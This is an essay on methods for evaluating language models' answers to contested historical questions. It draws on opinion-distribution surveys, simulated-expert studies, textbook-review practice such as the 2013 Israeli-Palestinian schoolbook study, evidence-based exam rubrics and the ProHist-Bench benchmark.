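Baan and colleagues' 2022 paper suggests a practical way to allow for this. To estimate how close a very good forecast could realistically get, they drew 20 of the 100 human judgements on each item and measured how far those 20 were from the full set. Evaluators could similarly split the respondents to a survey of historians in half and check how well one half predicts the other. A model that predicts the second half as well as the first half does has done about as well as the test can measure.

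Evaluators also have to decide how to combine the panels. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) sets out a general method for turning a public opinion survey into a target by adding up the respondents' answers, giving each person equal weight or a weight that corrects for uneven sampling. If evaluators weight Whaples's two groups by their numbers in the association, the specific forecast is again closer to the combined shares, at a distance of 0.13 compared with 0.24 for the uniform forecast. However, the combined shares describe neither discipline well.

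### How well models estimate public opinion

Much of the evidence on whether models can reproduce a distribution of opinion concerns the general public. In *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues compared two ways of getting such a distribution from a model, using 59 questions about economic issues from a 2019 Pew survey of Americans. One was to ask the model for the percentages, and the other was to have it answer many times as an individual respondent and count the results.

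They tested three open models in two versions each. A base model has only learned to continue text, while a post-trained model has had further training to act as an assistant. The table gives the average total variation distance from the survey results, for the public as a whole and six groups within it.

| Model | Stated percentages | Sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 0.236 | 0.263 |
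| Qwen3-14B, post-trained | 0.213 | 0.458 |
| Olmo-3-7B, base | 0.278 | 0.248 |
| Olmo-3-7B, post-trained | 0.285 | 0.372 |
| Olmo-3-32B, base | 0.223 | 0.274 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, post-trained | 0.185 | 0.427 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.142 | not tested |
| Uniform forecast | 0.271 | not applicable |

All three post-trained models did worse than a uniform forecast when the researchers sampled their answers, because their replies varied too little. They did much better when they stated percentages, although the smallest still did slightly worse than the uniform forecast. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model in the study, was about half as far from the public's answers as a uniform forecast was.

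A model judge sorted the sampled replies into the survey's options, and it agreed only moderately with an expert (0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Some of the error in the last column may therefore come from the judge. But a separate check without a judge, which used the models' probabilities for each option, supported the main findings.

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, compared the percentages that models state with the probabilities they give to each option when they answer. They asked three models to predict the answers of national groups in the World Values Survey. The two methods gave different most likely answers on 37% of questions.

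Liu and colleagues blended the two distributions to reconcile them. Across six models and three sets of survey questions, this raised agreement on the most likely answer from 71.6% to 95.6%, but the average total variation distance from the public also rose, from 0.288 to 0.338. Blending may be useful for simulating respondents, but it is the wrong approach for historical questions because it pulls the model's report of what historians think towards its own answer. A model should be able to report that most historians reject a claim even when it would accept the claim itself.

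Their results also show how an even split can inflate a model's score. Of 66 countries and regions, Mongolia was the second-closest match to one model's stated percentages, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers were spread almost evenly, so a vague forecast was close to them. A vague forecast would also be close to the economists' answers on the New Deal. A test with only evenly divided questions would reward a model that always replied that historians are split, so a test should also include questions with clear majorities and report how much each model improves on a uniform forecast.

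Opinion also changes over time. *ChronoCulture* (2026) asks models to estimate how people in a named country answered in a named year, such as France in 2010. A test based on Whaples's results would likewise have to specify American economic historians in the mid-1990s. Otherwise it could penalise a model for correctly describing current opinion.

### Simulated experts

Researchers in several studies have tried to reproduce specialists' opinions by having a model answer as each specialist. In *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), Graham, Harvey and Jha used GPT-5.4 to simulate the finance chiefs of public companies, who had rated their optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100. The model received a profile of the company, an instruction to use only information from before the survey date and, where available, the person's earlier answers. The researchers compared its predicted ratings with 6,075 real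 responses from 2002 to 2025.

The averages were fairly close, at 56.6 for the model and 60.1 for the finance chiefs. But within each quarter the simulated answers were less spread out, with an average standard deviation of 12.3 compared with 16.5. The ratio of the two averaged 0.75. It was 0.90 for people whose earlier answers the model had seen and 0.26 for people answering for the first time.

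Simulated historians would probably also agree with one another too much if the model were given only their field and university. Giving it their earlier work might restore some of the disagreement. But if the model were given what each historian wrote about 1914, it could record their positions directly, and simulating them would add little.

The evidence from economic forecasting is more mixed. In *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, Hansen, Horton and colleagues (2025) simulated forecasters using the characteristics of real ones and report that the simulated predictions closely matched the human ones in both accuracy and distribution. Graham and colleagues point out that, in the same results, the simulated forecasts are visibly more concentrated than the human ones for most of the quarters and variables shown.

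Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025), in *Can Machines Philosophize?*, studied the dispute over whether science describes the world as it really is, which is closer to historical interpretation. They simulated 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science who had rated 30 statements from 0 to 100. The average simulated ratings differed from the real ones by 8.4 points for physicists and 8.9 for philosophers, but the simulated ratings again varied too little. Their standard deviations were smaller than the real ones by an average of 14.7 points for physicists and 12.2 for philosophers.

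The simulated ratings also clustered around a middle value, while the real ones were either spread across the scale or bunched near one end. An average can hide this difference. If half of a group rates a statement 0 and the other half rates it 100, the average is 50, the same as if everyone had rated it 50. A reader who saw only the average would conclude that the field was undecided when it was sharply divided.

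The model was GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now very old, so newer ones may do better. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera chose it because it came out before the survey and so could not have memorised the results. The philosophers' profiles stated their positions in the debate, so the model had to infer much less about them than about the physicists.

### Economists, and the missing test on historians

The closest existing test to the one this view calls for is in economics. In *Silicon Experts* (2026), Gürdal and Torul compared the responses of 15 models with 45,983 answers that 179 leading economists had given to 885 propositions since 2011. Each model chose one of five options from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", gave a short reason and rated its confidence from 1 to 10.

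Gemini 3.0 Flash did best, matching the economists' most common answer on 64.6% of the propositions, followed by GPT-5.2 at 63.6%. The models chose "strongly agree" only 0.1% of the time, compared with 13.1% for the economists, and chose "agree" far more often than the economists did.

Models did worse where economists disagreed more. Disagreement and uncertainty among the economists explained most of the models' apparent decline in performance on recent questions. When Gürdal and Torul controlled for both, the yearly trend shrank by about 74% and was no longer statistically significant.

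This result may understate how well the models capture the disputes, because the test compares a single vote with the economists' most common answer and gives a model no way to indicate that the profession is split. The most common answer is also a less meaningful standard when only 40% of the panel chose it, a limitation that Gürdal and Torul acknowledge.

Their calibration results have the problem that Baan and colleagues identified in 2022, because an economist with a minority view counts as wrong, however good her reasons. Thirteen of the 15 models had a lower calibration error than the economists, whose error was 0.218. The most confident economists matched the majority less often than moderately confident ones did. Richard Evans, the only one of the BBC's ten historians to name Serbia alone, would look overconfident in such a test if he were sure of his answer.

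No published test appears to have scored a language model against a survey of historians. The closest tests on historical material use other targets. *Chronologic* (2026) can use Brier scores and accepts several answers to some questions, but its answers come from historical texts and represent what people in the past might have said. *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (2025) compares models' answers about contested claims, given in several languages, with the consensus among the models, which may not match what historians think.

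Evaluators could build a first version from Whaples's 40 propositions, since the percentages are public. The main weakness of these percentages is that a model may have memorised them. Graham and colleagues avoided this by using individual survey answers that had never been public, under an agreement that kept them out of training data. A new survey of historians could also avoid it if the results were withheld until the models had answered. Each proposition would need its own distribution, even where several are rival explanations of the same event, as with the farmers' protests.

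### Turning prose into proportions

Most users ask for an explanation, not a row of percentages, so evaluators have to work out what proportions a prose answer conveys. They could list the main positions in advance, have several readers or a model judge estimate the share of historians that the answer attributes to each, and compare these estimates with the survey results.

Words such as "most" make this difficult, because they can reasonably describe anything from a narrow majority to near-unanimity. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, study a related problem with words like "probably", which different readers take to mean different probabilities. They represent each answer by a range of possible readings instead of a single number, which would record the average reading but not how closely readers agree.

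Averaging readers' estimates before measuring their accuracy can hide serious errors. Suppose a model writes, "Most historians reject this claim about the New Deal, though some accept parts of it." One reader takes this to mean that 10% agree, 30% agree with provisos and 60% disagree. Another takes it to mean 2%, 8% and 90%. The average of the two is 6%, 19% and 75%, which is only 0.02 from the distribution of views among Whaples's historians. The answer therefore gets an almost perfect score, even though the readers' own estimates are 0.13 and 0.17 away. Evaluators should calculate the distance for each reader before averaging.

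To convert prose, Gürdal and Torul instead had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write five sample justifications for each proposition, one for each option from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A program then scored how similar each model's stated reason was to each sample and converted the scores into percentages. The conversion magnifies small differences, so a sample whose score is 0.02 higher than another's gets about seven times the weight.

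The percentages gave "strongly agree" an average weight of 22.3%, although models had almost never chosen it. Gürdal and Torul conclude that the models' reasoning shows more conviction than their votes. The conversion may also have added errors, since Gemini 3.0 Flash's match with the economists fell from 64.6% to 37.6%. Even without such errors, the percentages measure which option a model's reason resembles. A model could argue strongly against the New Deal claim and still be able to report correctly that a quarter of historians accept it at least in part, but this method would not detect that ability.

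Some answers do not indicate how many historians hold each view. A judge might then guess the proportions from the order of the views or the space each gets, but a model may put an unusual theory first because it needs more explanation. It is better to let the judge record that the proportions are missing and count this as an omission.

Evaluators could also ask the model, after it has written its explanation, what percentage of scholars hold each view. This takes little effort and avoids having to interpret the explanation, but it tests what the model knows, which the explanation may not have told the user. Asking ordinary readers to estimate the percentages before and after reading the answer would show what they learned from it, but would take much more work.

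Even an accurate conversion leaves out much of what a historical answer should contain. A model that explained the likely provisos to Whaples's propositions would not score any higher. Proportions also omit the reasons for each position. An answer could give the right share of historians who accept Fischer's view of 1914 but misdescribe his evidence, and none of the three distance measures would detect the mistake.

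## How historians judge textbooks on contested subjects

Historians were judging short accounts of disputed events, mostly in school textbooks, long before language models existed. Like a model's answer, a textbook condenses a dispute into a few paragraphs for readers who mostly can't check it. After the First World War, teachers' associations and the League of Nations began comparing the schoolbooks of former enemies. According to Pingel's *UNESCO Guidebook on Textbook Research and Textbook Revision*, twenty-six states signed a declaration on the subject in the 1930s, although some of the most powerful countries refused. UNESCO resumed the work after 1945. In 1951 the German historian Georg Eckert founded a research institute in Braunschweig, now named after him, which has advised on many of the projects since.

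### From a shelf of books to a finding

Reviewers first choose a sample of textbooks. They take successive books from one country to see how the treatment of a topic has changed, or current books from as wide an area as possible to see what pupils read now. If they don't know which books schools use most, they ask teachers and booksellers. Pingel also tells them to record each book's total length, because a slim volume cannot give a topic as much space as a three-part illustrated series.

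Reviewers should publish the rule they used to choose textbooks. The Georg Eckert Institute's *Report on Palestinian Textbooks* examined 156 of the 309 available volumes, covering every subject and school year, with a balance between years of publication. The Dublin Review of Books' *Are Irish Schoolbooks Anti-Semitic* criticises another report for never explaining why it examined some Irish textbooks and left out others. Without that explanation, readers cannot tell whether the quoted passages are typical.

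Reviewers next define their categories, which they can do in two ways. They can list what a good account should contain and check each book against the list. For July 1914, the list might include the blank cheque, the ultimatum to Serbia and Russia's first steps towards mobilisation. This makes omissions easy to see, but Pingel warns that it tends to produce demands for more and more content. Reviewers can instead read first and derive the categories from the text. They might then notice that a book explains German decisions by fear and Russian ones by ambition, which no list of events would have revealed.

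Either way, the reviewers write the categories into a manual and apply it passage by passage. Some of this coding is plain counting, such as how many pages a topic gets or how often a country's name appears. Pingel shows the limits of counting with a study of Spanish textbooks that followed the same curriculum but gave Europe very different shares of their space. The shares show how much each author cared about national history, but finding out whether the author wrote about it in a nationalistic way takes close reading. Checklists have a similar weakness. A Canadian form asks yes-or-no questions such as whether a book helps students appreciate cultural diversity. Michael Tulley and Roger Farr objected that such forms record whether a feature is present, however badly the book handles it.

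Before the main coding starts, several reviewers code the same text independently. They then discuss where their results differ and revise the manual until they all interpret each category the same way. In projects between countries, each side usually examines the other's books as well as its own, so this stage also reveals differences in what the two sides consider normal.

Historians then read closely for what the counts miss. Pingel suggests asking what an author feels a need to explain and what the author takes for granted. Word choice matters too, since one country's textbooks may describe a war of liberation where another's describe a brief revolt against a legitimate government. Textbooks also contain long stretches of passive voice, which can hide who did what. "Belgium was invaded" leaves out the invader, whom "German troops invaded Belgium" names. "War broke out" goes further and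 presents a series of decisions as an event that no one caused.

A textbook's impersonal style also makes it seem more objective than it is. Pingel notes that students tend to regard the textbook as their most trustworthy source, and suggests telling them how teams of authors put it together. Chatbots write in much the same style, so reviewers of their answers have the same reason not to mistake a neutral tone for objectivity.

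### Multiperspectivity

Reviewers also ask whose viewpoint a book presents. The Council of Europe's *Integrating Multiperspectivity in the History Classroom* quotes Robert Stradling's definition of multiperspectivity as "a way of viewing, and a predisposition to view" historical events, people and cultures from different perspectives. In practice, a teacher or author presents an event from several relevant viewpoints. Stradling says in his Council of Europe guide for teachers, *Multiperspectivity in History Teaching*, that the term was rare in school history before the 1990s, although the German historian Bodo von Borries traced discussion of the idea to the early 1970s. Johnson (2023), in *A short history of the Council of Europe’s efforts to implement multiperspectivity*, lists the questions multiperspectivity prompts: which narratives get the most space, whose point of view readers are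 learning from, and whose voices are missing.

Presenting several viewpoints from the past is different from presenting several historians' interpretations. A chapter on 1914 could quote a Serbian nationalist, an Austrian minister and a Belgian villager, yet rely entirely on Fischer's thesis to explain the war. Another could present Fischer and Clark fairly without quoting anyone who lived through the crisis. Textbook reviewers and anyone scoring a model should record the two separately, because a judge could easily credit three quoted participants as three schools of thought.

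Adding viewpoints does not always improve a textbook. Pingel describes how a separate account for every minority can make a textbook indigestible, and how each group that gains a place encourages others to claim one. Exams can also undo the effort to present several viewpoints, because pupils will learn a single answer if only that answer earns marks in the final paper.

### The 2013 study of Israeli and Palestinian schoolbooks

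Israeli officials had long accused Palestinian schools of teaching hatred, usually citing selected passages. In 2009 a council of Jewish, Muslim and Christian leaders in Jerusalem commissioned a study to judge both sides' textbooks by the same rules. The Forward's *Palestinian Textbooks Don’t Vilify Jews, New Study Reveals* reports that the US State Department funded the study with a $590,000 grant. Bruce Wexler, a psychiatrist at Yale, designed the study, and Daniel Bar-Tal of Tel Aviv University and Sami Adwan of Bethlehem University led the research. They released their report, "Victims of Our Own Narratives?", in February 2013.

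The researchers first acquired 486 Israeli and 141 Palestinian books, according to The Forward. The final analysis covered 74 Israeli and 94 Palestinian books, so the Israeli results depend more on which books the researchers kept. Research assistants fluent in Hebrew and Arabic picked out about 3,000 poems, stories, photographs and other items. They rated each portrayal of the other side on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive". Israelis coded about two-thirds of the Israeli books and Palestinians coded the rest, while coders from both groups worked on the Palestinian books. *Textbook study faults Israelis and Palestinians* (Hadid, 2013) reports that the coders entered their ratings remotely into a database at Yale, so that nobody could see the emerging results and adjust to them.

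| | Israeli state schools | Ultra-Orthodox schools | Palestinian schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages reviewed (approximate) | 16,000 | 3,500 | 10,000 |
| Passages on the other side rated negative or very negative | 49% | 73% | 84% |
| Extreme negative characterisations | 20 | 7 | 6 |
| The same, per 1,000 pages | 1.3 | 2.0 | 0.6 |

Dehumanising language was rare in all the books. One of the few Palestinian examples called an Israeli interrogation room a "slaughterhouse". The books differed much more in how often they portrayed the other side negatively. The Israeli state books contained the most self-criticism.

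The books seldom invented anything, which is the most useful finding for anyone who tests models. Both sides chose true events that suited their national story and left out the other people's religion, culture and daily life. Most of these books would have passed a check against an answer key of dates and names. Gershon Baskin, an Israeli member of the study's advisory panel, called omission the main problem on both sides.

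The maps in Israeli textbooks look worse than those in Palestinian textbooks, about the same, or better, depending on the measure. According to The Forward, 58% of Palestinian maps of the period after 1967 labelled the whole area between the Jordan and the Mediterranean as Palestine, while 76% of Israeli maps showed it as Israel with no boundary. Hadid's more detailed figures show that the 76% is 196 of the 258 Israeli maps that included this area. As a share of all 330 Israeli maps, it is 59%, almost the same as the Palestinian figure. Israeli maps acknowledged the other side more often, with 33 of the 258 (13%) marking areas of Palestinian self-rule, while 3 of 83 Palestinian maps (4%) showed Israel.

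Jewish Journal calls the coding "double blind" and reports that coders agreed on more than 90% of ratings. Raw agreement of this kind can flatter a study when one rating is very common. A standard correction, Cohen's kappa, compares the observed agreement *p*ₒ with the agreement *p*ₑ that coders would reach by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

On a simplified scale of "negative" and "other", two coders who each called 84% of passages negative at random would agree 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16² = 0.73), so 90% agreement gives a kappa of 0.63. If each called only 49% of passages negative, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 90% would give a kappa of 0.80. The study used a five-point scale, so these are not its actual values, but they show why evaluators should report kappa separately for each group of texts.

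### Objections to the study and the replies

Israel's Education Ministry had refused to cooperate and dismissed the results as biased and unprofessional. The Palestinian prime minister, Salam Fayyad, said they proved that Palestinian books contained no incitement, a generous reading given the 84% figure in the table. He still asked his education ministry to take account of the criticisms. Jihad Zarkarneh, the official in charge of Palestinian textbooks, answered that nobody could expect books written under military rule to praise the occupier.

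Fourteen of the 19 members of the advisory panel endorsed the findings. Arnon Groiss, one of the five who did not, listed hostile passages that he said the coders had missed. Wexler told the Yale Daily News that many of them came from sources outside the survey and concerned incitement in general. His reply answers the charge of careless coding but leaves open whether the survey should have been wider. Richter, another dissenter, objects in *The Palestinian-Israeli Textbook Study* that the study left out teachers' guides, homework and the rest of a child's educational environment. Pingel's guidebook supports keeping at least the teachers' guides separate, because pupils must be able to understand the textbook without them. A biased passage in a textbook is still biased even if the teacher's material is better, but a study of textbooks alone cannot establish what children learn.

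Yossi Kuperwasser, an Israeli official who monitored incitement, rejected the comparison. He argued that one side taught peace and the other taught the destruction of its neighbour, so applying the same categories to both was like comparing "apples and giraffes". Other critics said that a triumphant passage is more dangerous in a society that is more forgiving of terrorism. This may be true, but researchers would have to study readers to test it. Wexler argued for common rules because the alternative had been testimony to Congress from one person reading out selected passages.

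The most damaging criticism came from the opposite political side, from Nurit Peled-Elhanan, an Israeli scholar of language education. In an article in JfJfP's *Fall-out from textbook study*, a collection of reactions to the report, she argues that coding a textbook's content misses how the text persuades. The study gave Israeli books credit for describing massacres of Palestinians. One of those books acknowledges that most of the dead at Deir Yassin in 1948 were women, children or old people. It then cites claims that they died because they refused to leave their homes, and adds that the massacre still serves Arab propaganda. A coder looking for self-criticism would find it, although the passage as a whole excuses the killing.

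Peled-Elhanan also complains that the coders seem to have counted plain descriptions of the occupation as negative portrayals of Israelis. Some of the 84% may be accurate reporting of bad events. A count of negative statements cannot separate what happened from how the author slanted it. A program that counted unfavourable sentences about Germany in answers about 1914 would have the same problem, since an accurate answer has to include the invasion of Belgium.

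The study held up reasonably well despite this reception and later appeared in a peer-reviewed journal as *Portrayal of the Other in Palestinian and Israeli Schoolbooks*. The Georg Eckert Institute also found one-sided accounts in Palestinian books from 2017 to 2019, which used the word "Israel" fairly rarely and usually wrote "(Zionist) occupation" instead, although the same books had adopted international standards on human rights education. Reviewers using different methods thus reached similarly mixed findings, which is better evidence than a high rate of agreement within one team.

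### Negotiating one text

Some historians have tried to write textbooks for both sides of a dispute, as well as reviewing existing ones. In the older approach, a commission from both countries agrees on a single account. Pingel calls this the consensus model, in which the two sides emphasise what they have in common and play down what remains unsettled.

The German-Polish recommendations of the 1970s show the benefits and limits of this approach. Historians from both countries agreed on an account that ran from the Middle Ages to the post-war years, while politicians were still arguing about the border. But the commission had to describe the expulsion of Germans after the war in terms that the two sides were likely to teach differently. It also left out the Hitler-Stalin Pact of 1939, because Poland's communist government was a Soviet ally. Readers could not have known from the agreed text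 that the commission had omitted one of the most important events in the history of the two countries.

France and Germany later produced a full textbook. A Franco-German youth parliament proposed it in 2003, the two governments appointed experts to set the requirements, and a French and a German publisher worked on it together. The first volume appeared in 2006. It covers European and world history as well as relations between the two countries, and pupils in both countries can read the same chapters in their own language. Most schools never adopted it, and those that did used it mainly in bilingual classes. France and the sixteen German states each set their own syllabus, and a book that has to fit all of them usually suits each one less well than a book written for it alone.

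The joint book still encouraged similar projects. A German-Polish team started its own, and scholars and teachers from China, Japan and South Korea, working without their governments, wrote a common history of modern East Asia. The official Korean-Japanese commission, however, could not agree on a common interpretation. The method seems to require a political settlement first, or at least two governments that want one.

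### Printing two narratives side by side

Adwan and the Israeli psychologist Dan Bar-On had earlier brought Israeli and Palestinian teachers together to write *Learning Each Other's Historical Narrative*, which first appeared in 2003. Each page has an Israeli account of an event on one side and a Palestinian account on the other, with a blank space between them for the pupil's notes. In the chapter on 1948, pupils read about the War of Independence in one column and the Nakba, or catastrophe, in the other.

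The teachers could finish the book during a violent uprising because nobody had to give up a claim. A commission working towards a single text would probably have collapsed. Pupils who used the book read the other side's account in that side's own words, which the schoolbooks in the 2013 study rarely included. But neither education ministry adopted it, and in 2010 Israel's ministry ordered a high school near the Gaza border to stop teaching from it.

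The two-column format also leaves out Israeli historians who dispute their own country's account of 1948 and Palestinians who dispute theirs. Where the two narratives contradict each other on a fact, the format doesn't show which has better evidence. A language model that gives "the Israeli view" and "the Palestinian view" in two equal paragraphs has the same faults, without the classroom discussion that Adwan and Bar-On intended to accompany the columns.

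### Two disciplines explain the Great Depression

Textbooks can disagree even within one country. In *Teaching the Causes of Great Depression to College Students*, Horpedahl, Magness and Witcher (2022) compared how American college textbooks in history and economics explain the Great Depression. They chose nine history books by how often each appeared in a large database of course syllabuses. They also chose ten introductory economics books, partly to include authors with different political and methodological views.

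| Factor | History textbooks (of 9) | Economics textbooks (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Underconsumption: workers could not afford what industry produced | 9 | 0 |
| Income inequality | 8 | 1 |
| Contraction of aggregate demand, meaning total spending in the economy | 0 | 10 |
| Federal Reserve policy, bank failures or a shrinking money supply | 1 or 2 for each | 6 or 7 for each |

The history and economics textbooks explain the Great Depression very differently. The history books mostly attribute it to inequality and weak consumer demand, and a majority add the stock market crash. The economics books concentrate on falling spending and failures of monetary policy. The only economics book that mentions inequality is a recent textbook designed around the subject, and it treats inequality as a fact about the 1920s without listing it among the causes.

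Horpedahl and colleagues conclude that the history books don't match the research, and their argument is strong on underconsumption. They cite the economist Peter Temin's calculation that the shift of income towards the rich could explain a fall in consumption of only about 0.5% of national income, while consumption fell by 10% in 1930 alone. They suspect that historians picked up the theory from their sources, since many people in the 1930s believed it. A historian can report that belief as part of the story of the New Deal without adopting it as an explanation.

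The comparison is less even than it looks in the table, because Horpedahl and colleagues recorded explanations of the Depression in the history books but uses of the Depression to illustrate a concept in the economics books. They acknowledge that these uses were not always causes. An economics book could therefore score for bank failures by mentioning them in a chapter on how banks create money. Horpedahl and colleagues describe a careful reading of the history books but no independent second coding.

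The choice of categories also widens the reported gap between the two disciplines. One of the history books says that factory owners cut production "when demand leveled off", and another says that industry's capacity grew faster than effective demand. Horpedahl and colleagues classify both as underconsumption. This is defensible, because underconsumption theory attributes weak demand to the distribution of income, while the standard economic account attributes it to other shocks. But a coder with a broader category for falling demand could have put all 19 books in it and reported that the disciplines agree that demand fell but disagree about why. That description seems fairer, and it shows students what the disagreement is about.

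Their case is weaker when they urge historians to teach that economists agree on the primary cause of the Depression, a monetary contraction in which the Federal Reserve played a major role. Whaples's survey, which they use as evidence, found no such consensus, and it had no questions about inequality, underconsumption or the stock market crash. One of the reviews they quote finds "no established consensus" on what set off the Depression. Their evidence supports the narrower but still serious criticism that most of the history books omit an explanation that many specialists accept and nearly all would expect a student to know.

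### Applying these methods to a model's answers

Much of the coding procedure would work on model answers with little change. Evaluators can choose questions by a published rule, as Horpedahl and colleagues chose their history books, to avoid being accused of picking embarrassing examples. They can write a manual, test it on a few answers and have coders from opposing sides apply it independently. They could also include the checks for omission and hidden agency in a rubric without changing them.

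Blinding would work better with language models than with textbooks. A coder in the 2013 study could not see the overall results, but knew from the language and content whether an Israeli or a Palestinian had written the page. An evaluator can remove the model's name from an answer, shuffle it among answers from other models and mix in paragraphs by historians.

Joint commissions could also help, although they would have no fixed wording to negotiate. Historians who disagree about 1914 could agree on the points every good answer must include and separately list the points they couldn't agree on. The evaluator would then at least know about gaps like the one the German-Polish commission left.

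Other procedures rely on a fixed text. Someone who has read every map in a set of schoolbooks can state exactly how many leave out Israel. Evaluators can't read every answer a model might give, so they have to estimate how often it leaves something out, and small samples are poor evidence. If a model omits Fischer from 26% of its answers about 1914, there is about a 5% chance that ten answers will all mention him. Ruling out an omission rate above 5% with 95% confidence takes about 60 answers that all mention him.

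A textbook also stays in use long enough for a slow review to matter. Coding the Israeli and Palestinian books took from August 2009 to December 2011, and many of the books were still in classrooms when the report came out. A company may replace a chatbot's model several times in that time. Reviewers can ask a textbook publisher to correct a particular page and check for the correction in the next edition. A model has no such page, and a developer who fixes one answer may change others.

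Omissions are harder to judge in a chatbot's answer than in a textbook because the user can ask what was left out. Pingel's rule about teachers' guides is sensible here too. The first answer should be adequate without the help that might come later, because a user who has never heard of Fischer will not know to ask about him.

A minister, a parent and a historian can read the same textbook and argue about the same sentence, as Peled-Elhanan did with the passage on Deir Yassin, but two people who ask a chatbot the same question may get different answers. To give readers the same text to argue about, evaluators would have to publish every answer they scored, with the exact prompt, model version and date.

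## The view that answers should be scored by how they handle evidence

Two pupils can give opposite explanations of the First World War and both earn top marks, because history examiners mainly reward the way a candidate uses evidence. AQA (2023), an English exam board, gives its A-level examiners a list of points candidates might make, but tells them that the list is not prescriptive and that they should judge any legitimate answer on its merits. Vague or unsupported comments are typical of the lowest band.

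A specimen paper from the exam board AQA pairs a complaint about the peace terms of 1919 with the Allied reply, which holds Germany responsible for the war's destruction. Candidates can earn credit by noticing that the reply reflects the views of Georges Clemenceau, the French prime minister, or by analysing its argument. They do not have to decide whether the Allies were right. In the *Guide to assessment for A Level History Units 1, 2 and 3* (2020) from OCR, another exam board, candidates assess four sources as evidence of how far H. H. Asquith was responsible for splitting the Liberal Party in 1916, and must connect their criticism of each source to that question.

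Supporters of this view would mark models in the same way. Richard Evans's answer to the BBC, "Serbia", could earn full marks if he argued for it well, and evaluators would not need to know how many historians agree with him. The user also gets reasons she can check, which a bare verdict or a list of positions would not give her.

An answer key can entirely miss how well someone handles evidence. Dan Cohen, a historian with a doctorate in the field, got one answer right on the history section of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test written for AI systems.

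### Writing a rubric that both sides can satisfy

The criterion "uses evidence well" is too vague for graders to apply consistently. OHASSTA, an association of history teachers in Ontario, divides work with evidence into questioning, sourcing (asking who made a source and why), placing the source in context, drawing inferences, and checking the source against others. *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for automated marking, takes three rules from educational measurement. Each criterion should test one thing, describe something a grader can observe, and match the skill the test is meant to measure.

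The example answers that AQA publishes for younger pupils differ observably in how they use evidence. A Level 1 answer about a French postcard mentions Germany's wish for "a place in the sun" without connecting this to the card. A Level 2 answer explains what the card shows about German policy and why a country at war with Germany would print it.

The rubric below applies these ideas to the question "Why did war break out in 1914?" The last two columns show how opposing answers could each earn all 15 points.

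| Criterion | Points | An answer that blames Berlin and Vienna | An answer that stresses Russia and France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts the main decisions in order | 2 | Blank cheque, ultimatum, mobilisations, declarations of war | The same |
| Supports its main claim with two accurate pieces of evidence | 3 | The blank cheque, and an ultimatum that Vienna wrote to be refused | Russia's steps towards mobilisation on 24 and 25 July, and Poincaré's readiness to risk war |
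| Explains who produced a source and how that affects its value | 3 | Germany's published documents left out some of the Kaiser's revealing comments | Other governments also published documents to clear their own names |
| Gives the strongest evidence against its conclusion and answers it | 4 | Russia began preparing before any fighting, but preparing to defend oneself is different from attacking | The blank cheque made an Austrian war possible, but Russia's decision made it a European one |
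| Claims no more than the evidence supports | 3 | Germany risked a general war, which does not prove that it had planned one since 1912 | Russia widened the war, which does not prove that it wanted one from the start |

A model would get at most the two points for chronology if it blamed Japan, or if it listed five schools of thought without giving evidence for any of them.

Graders also have to check that the evidence exists and that quotations come from the source the answer names. In *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine* (2026), the historian Sand asked three chatbots what a Japanese schoolgirl had written in her diary about the battle of Saipan in 1944. Sand had translated the passage from a privately printed edition that is not online. DeepSeek replied that it knew of no verifiable source. ChatGPT made up quotations, and Gemini described the girl as a typist on Saipan, though she had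 spent the war in mainland Japan. The opening line Gemini quoted came from a real soldier's diary that is widely quoted online, so a grader who only searched for the words would have found them.

### ProHist-Bench

ProHist-Bench, from *Can LLMs Act as Historians?*, is the largest history test built this way. It has 400 questions about the examinations that selected Chinese officials for more than 1,300 years. Of these, 90 require defining a term, 150 require stating facts, 120 require historical reasoning, and 40 require writing an examination essay as a candidate of the time would have.

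Six historians each drafted 100 questions from a list of 125 sources and scholarly works, with reference answers and marking criteria. A second historian reviewed every question, and a third settled any disagreement. Two senior historians then checked the whole set. For most questions, the historians also tested their criteria on answers from language models and rewrote criteria that were too coarse. The final set has 10,891 criteria, about 27 per question.

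A model judge marks each criterion as met or not met. The score is the points earned, minus any penalties, as a percentage of the points available. Suppose a question is worth 80 points, and an answer earns 25 but loses five for fabricating a source. It scores 20 out of 80, or 25%.

The table gives scores on the 360 non-essay questions. For the second column, the prompt asked for a structured analysis and, where historians disagree, for the different views and the reasons for each.

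| Model | Standard prompt | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 28.1 | 34.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.9 | 26.6 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 26.7 | 31.0 |
| Kimi-K2 | 22.8 | 36.1 |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 14.1 | 19.9 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 13.0 | 26.0 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 2.7 | 4.6 |

None of the 18 models reached 30 with the standard prompt, and one failed to produce usable results. The paper concludes that the models fall well short of professional standards. However, the roughly 20 history professors and doctoral students who also took the test averaged 29.3 without books and 60.7 with them. The best models averaged about 34 in that comparison, better than the historians working from memory. The structured prompt doubled Claude's score, so part of the shortfall came from the standard prompt not making clear what the graders wanted. Newer models have since replaced most of those in the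 table.

DeepSeek-R1 was one of the models tested and also the judge. The team chose it from six candidates because its marks agreed best with historians' on 50 answers, with a correlation of 0.77. This agreement does not rule out a bias toward its own answers.

### Does ProHist-Bench require contested conclusions?

The team discarded questions that were too contested for it to define stable criteria. This makes it less likely that a criterion requires an answer to take one side of a live dispute, but it removes the questions for which a neutral rubric would be most useful.

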